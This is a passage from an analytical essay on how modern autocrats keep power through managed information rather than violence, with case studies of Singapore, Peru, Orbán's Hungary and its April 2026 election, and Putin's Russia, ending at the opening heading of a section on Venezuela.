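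An incompetent ruler therefore has to keep the elite quiet, either by censoring the media or by buying their silence with money and favours. He also uses propaganda to blame bad times on outside causes, and he can equip the police to put down an uprising. All of this uses money that could have raised living standards, and poor living standards make him look incompetent, which limits how much he can spend.

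According to *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), an earlier paper by Guriev and Treisman, censorship and co-optation are substitutes, because a ruler who has bribed a newspaper's owner doesn't need to censor the paper. Propaganda works better with either one, since a claim that the economy is thriving persuades more people when nobody contradicts it. The same country could end up combining propaganda with bribery or with censorship, depending on what members of the elite expect one another to do.

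The model also implies that an incompetent ruler's reputation can improve while living standards fall. As an invented example, suppose citizens put the chance that their ruler is competent at 50 per cent and will revolt if their estimate falls below that. Mild downturns occur in 40 per cent of years under competent rulers and 60 per cent under incompetent ones. The press never exposes a competent ruler, and an incompetent one silences it half the time. If a downturn comes and the press exposes nothing, citizens raise their estimate to about 57 per cent and do not revolt.

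After a year with a mild downturn and no exposé in the press, citizens should put the chance that the ruler is competent at 57 per cent, because the lack of an exposé is stronger evidence than the weak economy. After a second such year, they should put it at 64 per cent. A deep slump, of a kind six times as common under incompetent rulers, then lowers the chance to 37 per cent despite the continued lack of an exposé, and the ruler loses power. He also depends on citizens believing that the press might well have exposed an incompetent ruler. If they knew that every incompetent ruler silences the press, the first mild downturn would have lowered the chance to 40 per cent.

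Open violence hurts such a ruler because it makes him look unable to govern by ordinary means. In 2000 a tape that seemed to implicate Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, in the killing of a journalist set off protests that eventually led to the Orange Revolution. In the Philippines, soldiers shot the opposition leader Benigno Aquino in 1983, and the outrage helped bring down Ferdinand Marcos three years later. Guriev and Treisman also cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government killed more than 25 people while suppressing an unarmed protest. The killings provoked further mobilisation in 30 per cent of cases and defections from the security forces in 17 per cent.

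These figures also mean that in seven cases out of ten, the killings brought out no further crowds. Shooting protesters is risky for a ruler, but it often works. In the study, it backfired more often in richer countries and in those with opposition media, as the theory predicts. Guriev and Treisman therefore expect managed information to work best at middle levels of development, because repression is often cheaper in poor countries, and in highly developed ones the informed elite is too large to silence or buy off.

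### Lee's Singapore and Fujimori's Peru

Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, and Guriev and Treisman see him as a pioneer of the method. He got friendly shareholders into the main media companies so that their boards censored for him, and he sued journalists who still offended. After the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, he told China's premier, Li Peng, how he had once dealt with students occupying their schools. He cordoned off the buildings, cut the water and electricity, warned the parents that dysentery was about to spread, and waited until the students went home.

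Lee was less restrained early in his rule, when he held more than a hundred political prisoners. His government detained one former opposition member of parliament, Chia Thye Poh, without trial from 1966 to 1989. Singaporeans who behaved cautiously in the 1980s may have admired Lee's economic record, or remembered what had happened to people like Chia, or both. Singapore also fits the theory poorly in one respect, since Lee's party has never lost power even though the country is now among the richest and best-educated in the world.

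In Peru, Fujimori won the presidency in a free election in 1990 and closed Congress two years later with the army's help. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, organised death squads during the war against the Shining Path guerrillas but later preferred subtler methods. When an aide suggested threatening to kill a television owner, Montesinos refused, recalling the trouble such clumsiness had caused the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. Instead he had the owner stripped of his Peruvian citizenship, and the owner then lost his station under rules against foreign ownership of the media.

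Montesinos mostly used bribes. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, found that he paid a television owner about a hundred times as much as a judge or a politician, and paid one channel five times as much as all the opposition politicians combined. They conclude that the news media were the strongest check on the government, because the government was willing to pay the most to remove it.

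But a price also depends on how easily the buyer can go elsewhere. Montesinos needed only enough politicians for a majority and could pass over the greedy ones, whereas any television channel he failed to bribe could expose him. The prices therefore don't show that judges mattered a hundred times less than television. Still, later events support the main conclusion. In September 2000 a small cable channel that Montesinos did not control broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. Fujimori called new elections within days, and by the end of November he was in Japan and out of office.

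### Are dictators killing fewer people?

If rulers have been replacing fear with persuasion, violence by dictatorships should have fallen. Guriev and Treisman collected data on every leader who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years in a row. They counted a country as a non-democracy if it scored below 6 on the Polity scale, a widely used index that runs from −10 to +10.

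They then used more than 950 sources to estimate how many non-violent people each government had killed for political reasons, up to 2015. The count includes assassinations, executions, and shootings of protesters and other unarmed civilians. It also includes all deaths of political prisoners in custody, even those officials blamed on illness, but excludes deaths in two-sided fighting. They averaged the killings over each leader's years in office and grouped the leaders by the decade in which they took power.

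| Share of leaders who | Earlier group | Took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Had more than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| Did so, leaving out civil wars and leaders who served more than ten years | 61% (1970s) | 17% |
| Held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| Held more than 100 political prisoners in their peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
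| Faced accusations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

The second row accounts for two other possible explanations for the fall. Civil wars, during which governments kill more civilians, have become rarer since the 1990s, and leaders who took office in the 2000s had had less time to commit atrocities late in a long reign. Allowing for both makes the fall steeper. Most of the newer rulers had reduced the scale of repression, but the last two rows show that coercion remained common. Nearly half of these rulers held more than a hundred political prisoners at some point, and three-quarters faced accusations of torture.

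The figures don't show that managed information replaced the missing violence, so Guriev and Treisman look for evidence of this in the Gallup World Poll, which surveys about a thousand people in each country. They treat university-educated people as the informed elite. In countries with a free press, educated and other respondents were about equally likely to say the media had much freedom. Where governments censored heavily, educated people were less likely than others to say so, by up to almost eight percentage points. Educated people also approved of their country's leaders less than other respondents did in authoritarian states, but more in established democracies.

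This is what the theory predicts, but the eight-point gap is modest, which suggests that many people without degrees also noticed the censorship, or that many graduates did not. Gallup had hardly any data from openly violent dictatorships, so we cannot tell from the survey whether the gap is unique to informational autocracies.

### Doubts about the trend

Guriev and Treisman count only leaders who lasted at least five years, which could exaggerate the shift away from violence. If 60 of every 100 new dictators are violent in both the 1980s and the 2000s, and half of each group lasts five years in the 1980s, 60 per cent of the survivors from that decade are violent. If only eight of the 60 violent ones last that long in the 2000s, but half of the mild ones still do, the violent share of survivors falls to 29 per cent. New dictators would be no gentler than before, though violence would have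 become a much worse way of staying in power. The five-year cutoff also excludes rulers who relied on persuasion and quickly failed, so the data can't be used to work out how often persuasion succeeds.

Rulers may also have become better at hiding repression. Guriev and Treisman reply that human rights groups now watch more countries more closely, so older killings are more likely to be missing from the record. This is convincing for massacres and for thousands of prisoners, which are hard to conceal, but less so near the line of ten killings a year, where a few staged accidents could put a ruler in the wrong group. Rulers also charge dissidents with ordinary crimes, such as fraud or illegal elk hunting, or have them fired from their jobs. A journalist who understands why a colleague was jailed for fraud will be frightened even if the public isn't.

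Some of the milder rulers later turned to open repression. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after a coup attempt in 2016, a year after the killing data end, and Vladimir Putin's Russia also became far more repressive. Other cross-national studies link the personalisation of power to more repression, which counts against the theory because Guriev and Treisman say informational autocrats are most often personal rulers. Erdoğan could arrest so many people only because he already had the police and prisons to do it. Guriev and Treisman also note that a new dictator's early brutality may deter people for years.

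They also admit that the line between an informational autocracy and a weak democracy is fuzzy, and that Silvio Berlusconi's Italy had features of both. Elected politicians everywhere try to look more competent than they are. If the category includes leaders who would leave office after losing a vote, it partly describes democratic politicians staying in power without violence, which is unsurprising. Orbán's government is the clearest example of this difficulty.

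### How Orbán held power

Orbán, who had been prime minister from 1998 to 2002, returned to power in 2010. His party Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53 per cent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution. Hispán (2026) reports in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* that Fidesz used its majority to rewrite the constitution and the electoral system, and to fill the constitutional court, the prosecution service, the audit office and the media regulator with its own appointees. Pablo Hispán, a Spanish member of parliament, led the election observers of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly.

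The new electoral rules rewarded the largest party. Voters chose 106 of the 199 members in single constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes won, and the other 93 from party lists, with a compensation mechanism that also favoured the winner. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45 per cent of the list vote and 133 seats, again two-thirds of parliament. Propaganda had not persuaded most voters to support Fidesz, but the rules still gave it the power to change the constitution because the opposition was divided.

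Hungary's government managed the media mainly with money. It was the country's largest advertiser and favoured friendly outlets. According to Guriev and Treisman, it withheld state advertising from critical radio stations until they were weak enough for its allies to buy. In 2018 pro-government owners gave more than 400 newspapers, websites and broadcasters to a single foundation. Independent media survived, especially online, but had much less money and were weakest in the countryside. During the 2026 campaign the news on M1, the main public channel, gave the government about 43 per cent of its political airtime and the ruling party, Fidesz, another 22 per cent, mostly in a neutral or favourable tone. The opposition party Tisza got about 29 per cent, and its coverage was mostly negative.

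Patronage reached both rich and poor. Businessmen close to Orbán won large public contracts, and Lőrinc Mészáros, a gas fitter from Orbán's home village, became the richest man in the country. Some of the poorest villagers depended on public work schemes and local welfare. The International Election Observation Mission's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) mentions credible reports of vote buying and of people using these jobs and services to pressure Roma and other vulnerable voters. A villager who fears losing her job over her vote faces low-intensity coercion, even if no police are involved.

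Orbán's government used almost no political violence and held no political prisoners on the scale that Guriev and Treisman count. Its harshest recent measure against critics was the Sovereignty Protection Office, created in 2023, which accused journalists and campaign groups of serving foreign interests but could not issue binding decisions. From 2022 the government could also rule by decree under a state of danger that it repeatedly extended. It tried a stronger threat in June 2025, when the police banned the Budapest Pride march, but perhaps 100,000 people or more marched anyway and the police did not disperse them.

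### The election of April 2026

The challenge to Orbán came from his own circle. In February 2024 Hungary's president resigned after the public learned that she had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. Péter Magyar, the former husband of Orbán's justice minister, then publicly accused the government of corruption and took over a small party, Tisza. He had held posts in state companies and knew how the system worked. In Guriev and Treisman's terms, he was a member of the informed elite whom the ruler had failed to keep quiet. He reached the public through online video and hundreds of meetings in provincial towns.

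He also had a receptive audience. Inflation had passed 25 per cent in early 2023, the economy was stagnant and public services were getting worse. Several opposition parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote. Fidesz responded by claiming that Magyar served Ukraine and Brussels and would drag Hungary into the war, and Orbán used the word "war" twenty times in one speech in March. The party's official Facebook account posted an AI-generated video in which a little girl asks for her father and soldiers then execute him. Hispán cites monitoring which found that Fidesz politicians posted far more online than Tisza's candidates but got fewer reactions.

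This campaign differed from what Guriev and Treisman's theory leads us to expect. In the speeches they compared, words about violence made up 0.5 per cent of what informational autocrats said, against 1.4 per cent for openly violent dictators. Informational autocrats talked mostly about the economy and public services. Orbán could hardly run on his economic record in 2026, so he tried to make voters afraid of a foreign enemy.

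Hungarians voted on 12 April. Diplomacy & Trade (2026) gives the official count of list votes, and Hispán gives the seats.

| Party | List votes | Share of list vote | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 3,385,890 | 53.2% | 141 | 71% |
| Fidesz and Christian Democrats | 2,458,337 | 38.6% | 52 | 26% |
| Our Homeland (far right) | 358,372 | 5.6% | 6 | 3% |

Turnout was almost 80 per cent, a record. The electoral system now worked against the ruling party, which had designed it. With just over half the vote, Tisza won 96 of the 106 constituencies and enough seats overall to change the constitution.

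Orbán conceded defeat and congratulated Magyar the same night. He remained prime minister for almost four weeks, with his emergency powers still in force, but did not use them to stay in power. The new parliament met on 9 May and Magyar took office. His government ended the state of danger on 14 May, and on 15 June parliament amended the constitution to limit any prime minister to eight years in office. By then the government had also introduced bills to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office and to reform public broadcasting.

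### Whether Hungary was a dictatorship

One reading of these events is that rule without coercion has a limit, and Orbán reached it. This outcome roughly fits the theory of Guriev and Treisman, who concluded in 2015 that incompetent rulers survive as long as economic shocks are not too large. Hungary had a large shock, a well-informed insider spoke out, and many voters changed their minds although most television news still favoured the government. Orbán either had no force ready to make up for the lost support or chose not to use any.

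The other reading is that Orbán was never a dictator, so his defeat was an ordinary change of government after an unfair campaign. The Polity index gave Hungary its top score of 10 as late as 2018. Guriev and Treisman's data include only countries that score below 6, so Hungary's record cannot have contributed to the fall in killings they report. Yet their later book, *Spin Dictators*, presents Orbán as a leading example. The Polity score seems too generous, though. Hispán notes that international observers increasingly call the system Orbán built an "electoral autocracy", meaning that elections remained competitive but the governing party had entrenched large advantages.

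The second reading is closer to the truth on personal rule. Orbán had unusually tight control over appointments and policy for a European leader, and his courts seldom stopped him. But the International Election Observation Mission judged nearly all the vote counts it watched to be sound, opposition candidates could campaign freely, and the opposition had governed Budapest since 2019. Hungary also depended on money from the European Union, which had suspended part of it in 2022 over concerns about the rule of law. Orbán never asked the army or police to keep him in office after a defeat, and there is no sign that they would have done so.

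Hungary is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about dictatorship. After Orbán returned to power in 2010, biased news, patronage and favourable rules helped him win three more elections, but they could not preserve his majority once living standards had suffered and the opposition had united. We cannot say how many votes the biased news won him, because his vote share in 2010, before he controlled the public media, was about the same as in 2022.

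Orbán still had nearly two and a half million voters in 2026. The Nazis won 44 per cent of the vote in March 1933, only about five points more than Fidesz won in 2026, and Hitler used that support, together with stormtroopers and emergency decrees, to abolish elections. A devoted minority can be enough to keep a ruler in power if he has force behind him, but it is too small to win an honest count.

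Orbán also had less to fear from losing than most autocrats do. Among the departed leaders in Guriev and Treisman's data, 86 per cent of those with more than 10,000 political killings a year were dead, in prison or in exile within a year of leaving office, compared with 36 per cent of those with none. These figures don't prove that killing causes these outcomes, but a ruler with few victims can more easily imagine a safe retirement or a comeback. Avoiding violence may have helped Orbán stay popular, and it also made leaving office easier.

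### The four questions in Hungary

Orbán hardly had to use force. He kept his party and its wealthy allies loyal with office and contracts, and weakened critical media and campaign groups by regulating them, accusing them publicly and depriving them of money. Poor voters who depended on local officials for work or benefits came closest to being coerced.

Orbán's rule involved very few agents of coercion. The ordinary police and army had no political role comparable to the Gestapo's or that of Syria's intelligence agencies. In 2010 Orbán created a Counter Terrorism Centre and put his former bodyguard, János Hajdu, in charge of it, a small step towards personal control of the security forces, but the centre did nothing to prevent the transfer of power. Local officials and party activists mattered more. They could take away a job or a benefit but could not arrest anyone.

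The propaganda made Orbán's opponents seem dangerous or unpatriotic, and it probably helped him most where people got their news from television and regional papers. The electoral rules helped him at least as much in 2014, when they gave his party two-thirds of the seats with less than half the vote.

Orbán lost more than 15 percentage points in four years as he faced inflation, a scandal and a rival from his own side. He left office 27 days after the vote without having to be forced out.

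## Russia under Putin

Vladimir Putin has led Russia since the end of 1999. Unlike Orbán, he has not faced a real election for many years, because officials and courts keep serious rivals off the ballot. The main evidence of his support is therefore polling, and some respondents may be afraid to answer honestly. In polls by the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, his approval has rarely fallen below 60 per cent.

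In his first decade Putin fitted Guriev and Treisman's description of an informational autocrat fairly well. He took the main television channels from two unfriendly tycoons and jailed few opponents, while incomes grew quickly. The human rights group Memorial listed 195 political prisoners in October 2018, according to The Moscow Times' *Number of Political Prisoners in Russia Jumps to 195*. By the end of September 2026 its list had grown to 1,825. Whether Putin needed to jail more people because his popularity was failing depends first on how real that popularity was.

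### Polling people who may be afraid

A list experiment lets people express or withhold support without revealing their choice to the interviewer. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used this method in Levada surveys of about 1,600 Russians in January and March 2015. They randomly assigned each respondent to one of two groups. One group saw the names of three politicians, all leaders of parties that Putin tolerated, and the other saw the same names plus Putin's. Respondents said how many of the people on their list they supported, but not which ones.

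The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of Russians who supported Putin, from zero if nobody did to one if everybody did. In January the first group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the second 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent of Russians supported Putin, with a margin of error of about ten points. When Levada asked directly, 86 per cent said they supported him. Another list, with Stalin, Leonid Brezhnev and Boris Yeltsin, gave an estimate of 79 per cent. The researchers concluded that most of Putin's popularity was sincere.

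Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022 and found a much larger gap. This did not necessarily mean that frightened people were lying, even though by then Putin's agents had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny and his police had jailed him. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) also reports trying the method on politicians whom Russians had little reason to fear discussing, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

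| Politician and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79% | −7 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | −9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 48% | −21 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | −22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | −22 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | +1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | −21 |
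| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | −14 |

The figures for Putin all come from the list of past Soviet and Russian leaders. Artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount the items on longer lists, is a likelier explanation for these figures than hidden opposition. If one person in five counts one name too few on a list of four, and nobody does so on a list of three, the estimate falls by 20 points without anyone lying. Hidden opposition would mean that about a fifth of Russians were concealing their views of Putin in 2021, but also that about as many were pretending to admire Castro and Brezhnev.

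The result for Navalny supports this explanation. Admitting support for him was risky in 2021, so the list should have revealed hidden supporters, but it found hardly any. Deflation may have cancelled them out, in which case he was more popular than the polls suggested. Careless answers could also lower Putin's figure and raise Navalny's, by pulling every estimate towards 50 per cent. But they should also have raised the figure for Pavel Grudinin, a Communist candidate, which the list lowered from 30 to 18 per cent.

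Frye and colleagues think that Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls implied, but they do not claim to have proved it. Their results are more informative about changes in his support. Between June 2021 and June 2022 it rose by 15 points in both the direct answers and the list estimates. If the rise had come mainly from fear of new wartime laws, the direct answers should have risen much more than the list estimates. Polls still miss people who refuse to take part, and only 43 per cent of those Levada approached in June 2022 cooperated.

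### How long Crimea lasted

Putin's approval was about 65 per cent in January 2014. In March he annexed Crimea from Ukraine, almost without bloodshed, and by June his approval had passed 85 per cent. State television presented the annexation as the return of lost Russian land, and most Russians seem to have agreed. The political scientist Henry Hale has argued that part of the surge was a "reputational cascade", in which people professed support because everyone around them seemed to. Re: Russia likewise says that leaders' ratings run high in autocracies partly because people follow what they think is the majority, the news is controlled, and respondents fear the pollster.

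The rise in Putin's approval after the annexation of Crimea lasted about four years. In 2018 the government announced that it would raise the retirement age, and his approval fell from 82 per cent in April to 67 per cent in September, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Is Putin Less Popular?* (2018). By November 2020 it was 63 per cent, roughly where it had been before the annexation. Levada still found more than four in five Russians in favour of owning Crimea, but this no longer made up for their discontent over pensions.

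The full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had a similar effect. Putin's approval rose from 71 to 83 per cent within a month. It reached 89 per cent in September 2025, according to a talk by the Levada sociologist Alexei Levinson reported in Інше ТВ's *Чверть росіян відчувають гордість від війни* (2026). It then fell to 74 per cent in June 2026 (NV, *Putin's approval slides 5 percentage points in one month*, 2026) and recovered to 80 per cent by September. The state pollster, VTsIOM, found a steeper decline, to 65.6 per cent in late April. It then replaced half its telephone interviews with home visits, after which the rating rose (Zadorozhnyy, *After Putin approval rating hits wartime low, Russia's state pollster revises methodology*, 2026). VTsIOM said that it had been reaching too few people in some age groups, but people may also answer more cautiously when the interviewer knows where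 they live.

Many Russians support Putin's decisions more than they support the war. Levinson reported that at least 85 per cent of young people would back Putin if he decided to stop fighting. If he also gave back the occupied territory, support would drop to between 43 and 50 per cent among the young, and to 30 per cent or less among people over 65. Putin could probably end the war without losing public support, but he would find it harder to keep that support if he admitted defeat.

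Putin's approval also holds up despite considerable discontent. Levada Center's *Рейтинги ноября 2025 года* (2025) reports that 95 per cent of people who trusted television approved of him. Among Russians who thought the country was on the wrong path, only 46 per cent said they disapproved of him. Some of the rest may have been afraid to say so, and others may have blamed his officials, as many Germans had blamed local party bosses rather than Hitler.

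### Repression before and after the invasion

Putin had begun to rely more on force before the invasion. When Navalny returned to Moscow in January 2021 after recovering from the poisoning, the police arrested him at the airport and detained more than 11,000 people at the protests that followed. In June a court banned his organisations as extremist. In December, two months before the war, courts ordered Memorial to close. Some of its staff still count prisoners under the name Political Prisoners Memorial. Navalny died in an Arctic penal colony in February 2024.

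Eight days after the invasion of Ukraine, parliament made it a crime to repeatedly "discredit" the army or to spread "false information" about it, the latter punishable by up to fifteen years in prison. Police detained some 15,000 people at anti-war protests in about three weeks. Few people protested after that. The monitoring group OVD-Info counted 1,244 detentions at public events in 2024 and 362 in 2025, 38 of them at anti-war protests, according to Meduza's *Режим внушает мысль, что война и чрезвычайные меры — это надолго или навсегда* (2025).

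Protests became rarer even though some Russians still opposed the government. Almost a million people fled Russia in the first two years of the war, according to Egorov and Sonin's *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026). Many were young, educated and opposed to Putin, so the open border removed opponents he would otherwise have had to watch or jail. Other opponents stayed and waited. In August 2026 the Supreme Court heard an appeal by Yabloko, the only anti-war party, against its exclusion from that September's parliamentary election. Police detained more than 85 people outside the court, according to OVD-Info's *Elections 2026* (2026).

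The monitoring groups seem to disagree about whether repression is still growing. OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of new political cases fell to its pre-war level. Political Prisoners Memorial's *Barometer of Repression* (2026) finds about 500 new defendants every quarter, with no decline. The main reason is probably that OVD-Info leaves out most charges of treason, espionage and terrorism, because it cannot get enough information to tell which are political. Prosecutors have been moving from speech charges to these offences, so OVD-Info's count can fall while the arrests continue.

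Sentences have also grown longer. OVD-Info puts the average at eight years, up from six in 2021, and finds three times as many political convictions in 2025 as before the war. Because terms are longer, the prison population keeps rising even if the police arrest no more people than before. By February 2026 courts had reached 2,730 verdicts in political cases connected with the war, and The Insider's *Russia is persecuting more than 4,000 people in politically motivated cases* (2026) reports that none was an acquittal.

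The latest figures run to the end of September 2026 and come from The Insider's *FSB-linked charges appear in 67% of Russia's political cases in 2026* (2026). The FSB is the domestic security service that succeeded the KGB.

| Memorial's counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised political prisoners | 778 (November 2024) | 1,825 |
| Wider list of people held in apparently political cases | 5,567 (June 2026) | 5,740 |
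| New defendants inside Russia, January to September | 1,339 (2025) | 1,393 (2026) |
| of which for speech | 487 | 380 |
| of which for belonging to or helping banned groups | 219 | 328 |

The first row exaggerates the recent increase because Memorial adds a name only after studying the case. Infobae's *Una ONG denunció que Rusia tiene miles de presos perseguidos* (2024) reports that Sergei Davidis, who heads the list, called it the tip of the iceberg when it had 778 names, since many trials are secret. The wider list includes Ukrainian soldiers and residents of occupied Ukraine.

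The people behind these figures have changed too. Most of Putin's well-known opponents are now in prison or abroad, and VOA's *Human Rights Group* (2026) quotes the activist Anna Karetnikova, who says that the police have moved on to "tractor drivers, teachers, rural doctors". Prosecutions of Navalny's supporters, nearly all of them for donating to his foundation, doubled in a year to 143. Lawyers at Department One, a group that defends people accused of treason, say that officers sometimes create the crime, with an officer befriending someone online, asking for a photograph of the view from a window, and then arresting the person for treason and earning a promotion. Officers still want to advance their careers when there are few organised opponents left to arrest, and this may explain some recent cases better than any fear on Putin's part.

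Repression in Russia is still far from mass terror. Prosecutors there bring political charges against about one person in 80,000 each year, whereas Stalin's police arrested about one in a hundred in sixteen months. In the parts of Ukraine's Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions that Russia occupies, where Putin has less support, the rate of political charges is more than seven times as high as in Russia, even without counting abductions.

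Putin also kills more people than expected of an informational autocrat. Memorial counts at least 69 deaths from political repression since the invasion, twenty of them from beatings or torture, according to UA.News' *Since the start of the full-scale war in Russia* (2026). The 26 deaths in 2024 are well above Guriev and Treisman's threshold of ten political killings a year, but that threshold applies to the average over a ruler's whole time in office, and many of these victims were Ukrainian.

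### The mutiny of June 2023

Yevgeny Prigozhin commanded the Wagner Group, a private army that had captured the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut for Putin, largely with men recruited from prisons. He had spent months publicly accusing the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, of incompetence. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered forces like his to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended his independence.

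On the morning of 24 June Prigozhin's fighters occupied the army headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, from which generals were directing much of the war, and met no resistance. A column of several thousand men then drove north towards Moscow. It shot down several aircraft, killing more than ten airmen, and by his account came within about 200 kilometres of the capital. Putin denounced the mutiny on television as treason. That evening the president of Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko, announced a deal. Prigozhin turned back, and the government dropped the charges against him and his men. Two months later he died when his plane crashed. Western officials believe that someone destroyed it deliberately.

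Hardly anyone fought for either side during the Wagner mutiny of June 2023. The National Guard, a force of some 340,000 men that Putin had created in 2016 and placed under his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov, did not stop Wagner's column. Most soldiers along the road let it pass, but no regular unit joined Prigozhin, and generals who had been friendly to him appealed to him to stop. No crowd came out in Moscow to defend the president, while some residents of Rostov brought the mutineers food and cheered them as they left.

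Levada put Putin's approval at 81 per cent in June 2023, the month of the Wagner mutiny, and 82 per cent in July, so the mutiny barely affected it. PONARS Eurasia's *Why we should be confident that Putin is genuinely popular in Russia*, which reported the 2015 list experiments, had warned that such experiments cannot distinguish fervent supporters from "fair-weather supporters" who would desert him at the slightest provocation.

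Prigozhin's mutiny lasted only a day, and Putin never asked his supporters to do anything. When Turkish officers attempted a coup in 2016, Erdoğan appealed to the public by video call and thousands of people confronted the tanks. Russians might have done the same if Putin had asked. Prigozhin also insisted that he was marching against the ministers, not Putin, so loyal citizens and confused officers could reasonably wait to see what happened. Putin survived because the rest of the armed forces stayed out of it, and there is little visible evidence that they did so because of his popularity. Afterwards he gave the National Guard heavy weapons, which suggests that he saw the danger as military.

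### Loyal advisers and bad advice

Prigozhin complained that Putin kept loyal men who could not run a war. Egorov and Sonin explain why a rational ruler might do that. In their model, a ruler depends on an adviser to tell him when he is in danger. If warned, the ruler can take burdensome precautions and survive. But the adviser may falsely tell him he is safe, let him fall and collect a reward from whoever replaces him.

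A capable adviser is more dangerous to a ruler because he can better tell when betrayal will work. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the ruler is in real danger. The adviser gets 1 unit for honesty and 6 from the opposition if his lie brings the ruler down, but loses 4 if he lies and the ruler survives. An adviser who reads the signs correctly nine times in ten can be 69 per cent sure of the danger when the signs point to it. He would gain 2.9 units on average by lying, more than the 1 he gets for honesty, so he lies. An adviser who is right only six times in ten can be just 27 per cent sure. He would lose 1.3 units on average by lying, so he tells the truth.

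With the better adviser, the ruler falls whenever the danger is real, which is 20 per cent of the time. With the worse one, he falls only 8 per cent of the time but takes needless precautions 32 per cent of the time. A ruler who could retire quietly might accept the higher risk to avoid those precautions. One who expects to die if he loses power will choose the worse adviser. Repression makes this choice more likely, because a ruler who has killed his opponents can expect the same treatment from his successors. So a repressive ruler tends to surround himself with people who understand less, and then makes worse decisions. Wintrobe's dictator wants the truth but can't find it out, whereas this one gives up some of the truth to be safe.

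Egorov and Sonin's leading example is the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin had appointed as many as seven former bodyguards to high office, and before the war he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not support it. He expected a quick victory, but by their account the war became the bloodiest between states since 1945. The timing also fits their argument, since Putin had stepped up repression in the two years before the invasion.

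The theory explains the invasion only indirectly. It models how a ruler learns about threats to himself and is not presented as a theory of war. Its account of the poor decision about Ukraine rests on a further argument that men chosen for their loyalty will also give bad advice on other subjects. Better advisers might have made the same mistake, since many American officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Putin's advisers may also have been capable but afraid of him. At a televised meeting three days before the invasion, his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, looked more frightened than ignorant as he stammered through his answers and Putin told him to speak plainly.

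### Failing persuasion or a wartime opportunity

One explanation for the growth of repression is that Putin's persuasion had stopped working. His approval rating had fallen back to its level before the annexation of Crimea, Navalny's videos were reaching tens of millions of people online, and young Russians were abandoning state television. Putin responded by destroying the opposition's organisations in 2021, when he had no war to justify it.

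The other explanation is that Putin was still popular and the war gave him both a reason and an opportunity to jail more people. Most of the new offences concern the army, Ukraine or sabotage. Even at his lowest, about 60 per cent of Russians said they approved of him. The invasion raised his approval, so he was jailing more people when he seemed to need it least. A government at war can also call a critic a traitor and find many citizens who agree, which makes repression easier.

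The first explanation accounts better for the start of the crackdown and the second for its scale after February 2022. The two are compatible if Putin was worried about a well-organised minority rather than the majority. A ruler with 65 per cent approval still has tens of millions against him, and Navalny had shown that he could bring some of them onto the streets in more than a hundred towns.

Putin's approval fell by ten points between November 2025 and June 2026, but Memorial found only 4 per cent more new defendants in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, though on graver charges. If Putin used arrests to make up for lost support, the increase should have been much larger. He may have thought he already had enough force. The government restricted the internet further and kept Yabloko off the ballot, which required few extra prisoners.

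### The four questions in Russia

Putin first coerced organised opponents. After the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, he also coerced people who publicly opposed the war or helped those who did. The only armed challenge to him was led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, whom he had made rich and powerful.

The police and the National Guard together have more than a million members, or about one for every 140 Russians. The FSB has more, but keeps the number secret. Most police officers deal with ordinary crime, but they can also clear protesters from a square. Protests under Putin have not severely tested their loyalty, because none has been large enough to make them doubt that they would win.

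State media have persuaded many Russians to blame others for the war. According to Levinson, 65 per cent blame the United States and NATO for the deaths and destruction in Ukraine, and 6 per cent blame Russia. Persuasion has worked much less well for recruiting soldiers. When Putin called up 300,000 men in September 2022, several hundred thousand people left the country and his approval fell by six points. Since then he has recruited mainly with money, offering volunteers in some regions more than two years' average pay for signing up. About three-quarters of Russians think another mobilisation is unnecessary.

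Putin has survived the failure of his initial plan for invading Ukraine, sanctions, the 2022 mobilization and the 2023 Wagner mutiny. Popular approval helped him through the first three by keeping discontent private and scattered. During the mutiny, he had to rely on mediation by the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, and on the mutiny's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, losing his nerve.

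## Venezuela under Chávez and Maduro

Putin has had both popular support and control of the police in Russia for more than a quarter of a century, so it is hard to tell how much each has done to keep him in power. Venezuela allows a rough comparison. Hugo Chávez, who governed from 1999 until his death in 2013, had millions of devoted followers and held few political prisoners. His chosen successor, Nicolás Maduro, inherited his party, courts, broadcasters and army but not his appeal, and used far more force. The comparison is only rough because the economy also collapsed under Maduro, and a more popular ruler might have needed force too.

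### How Chávez gathered power

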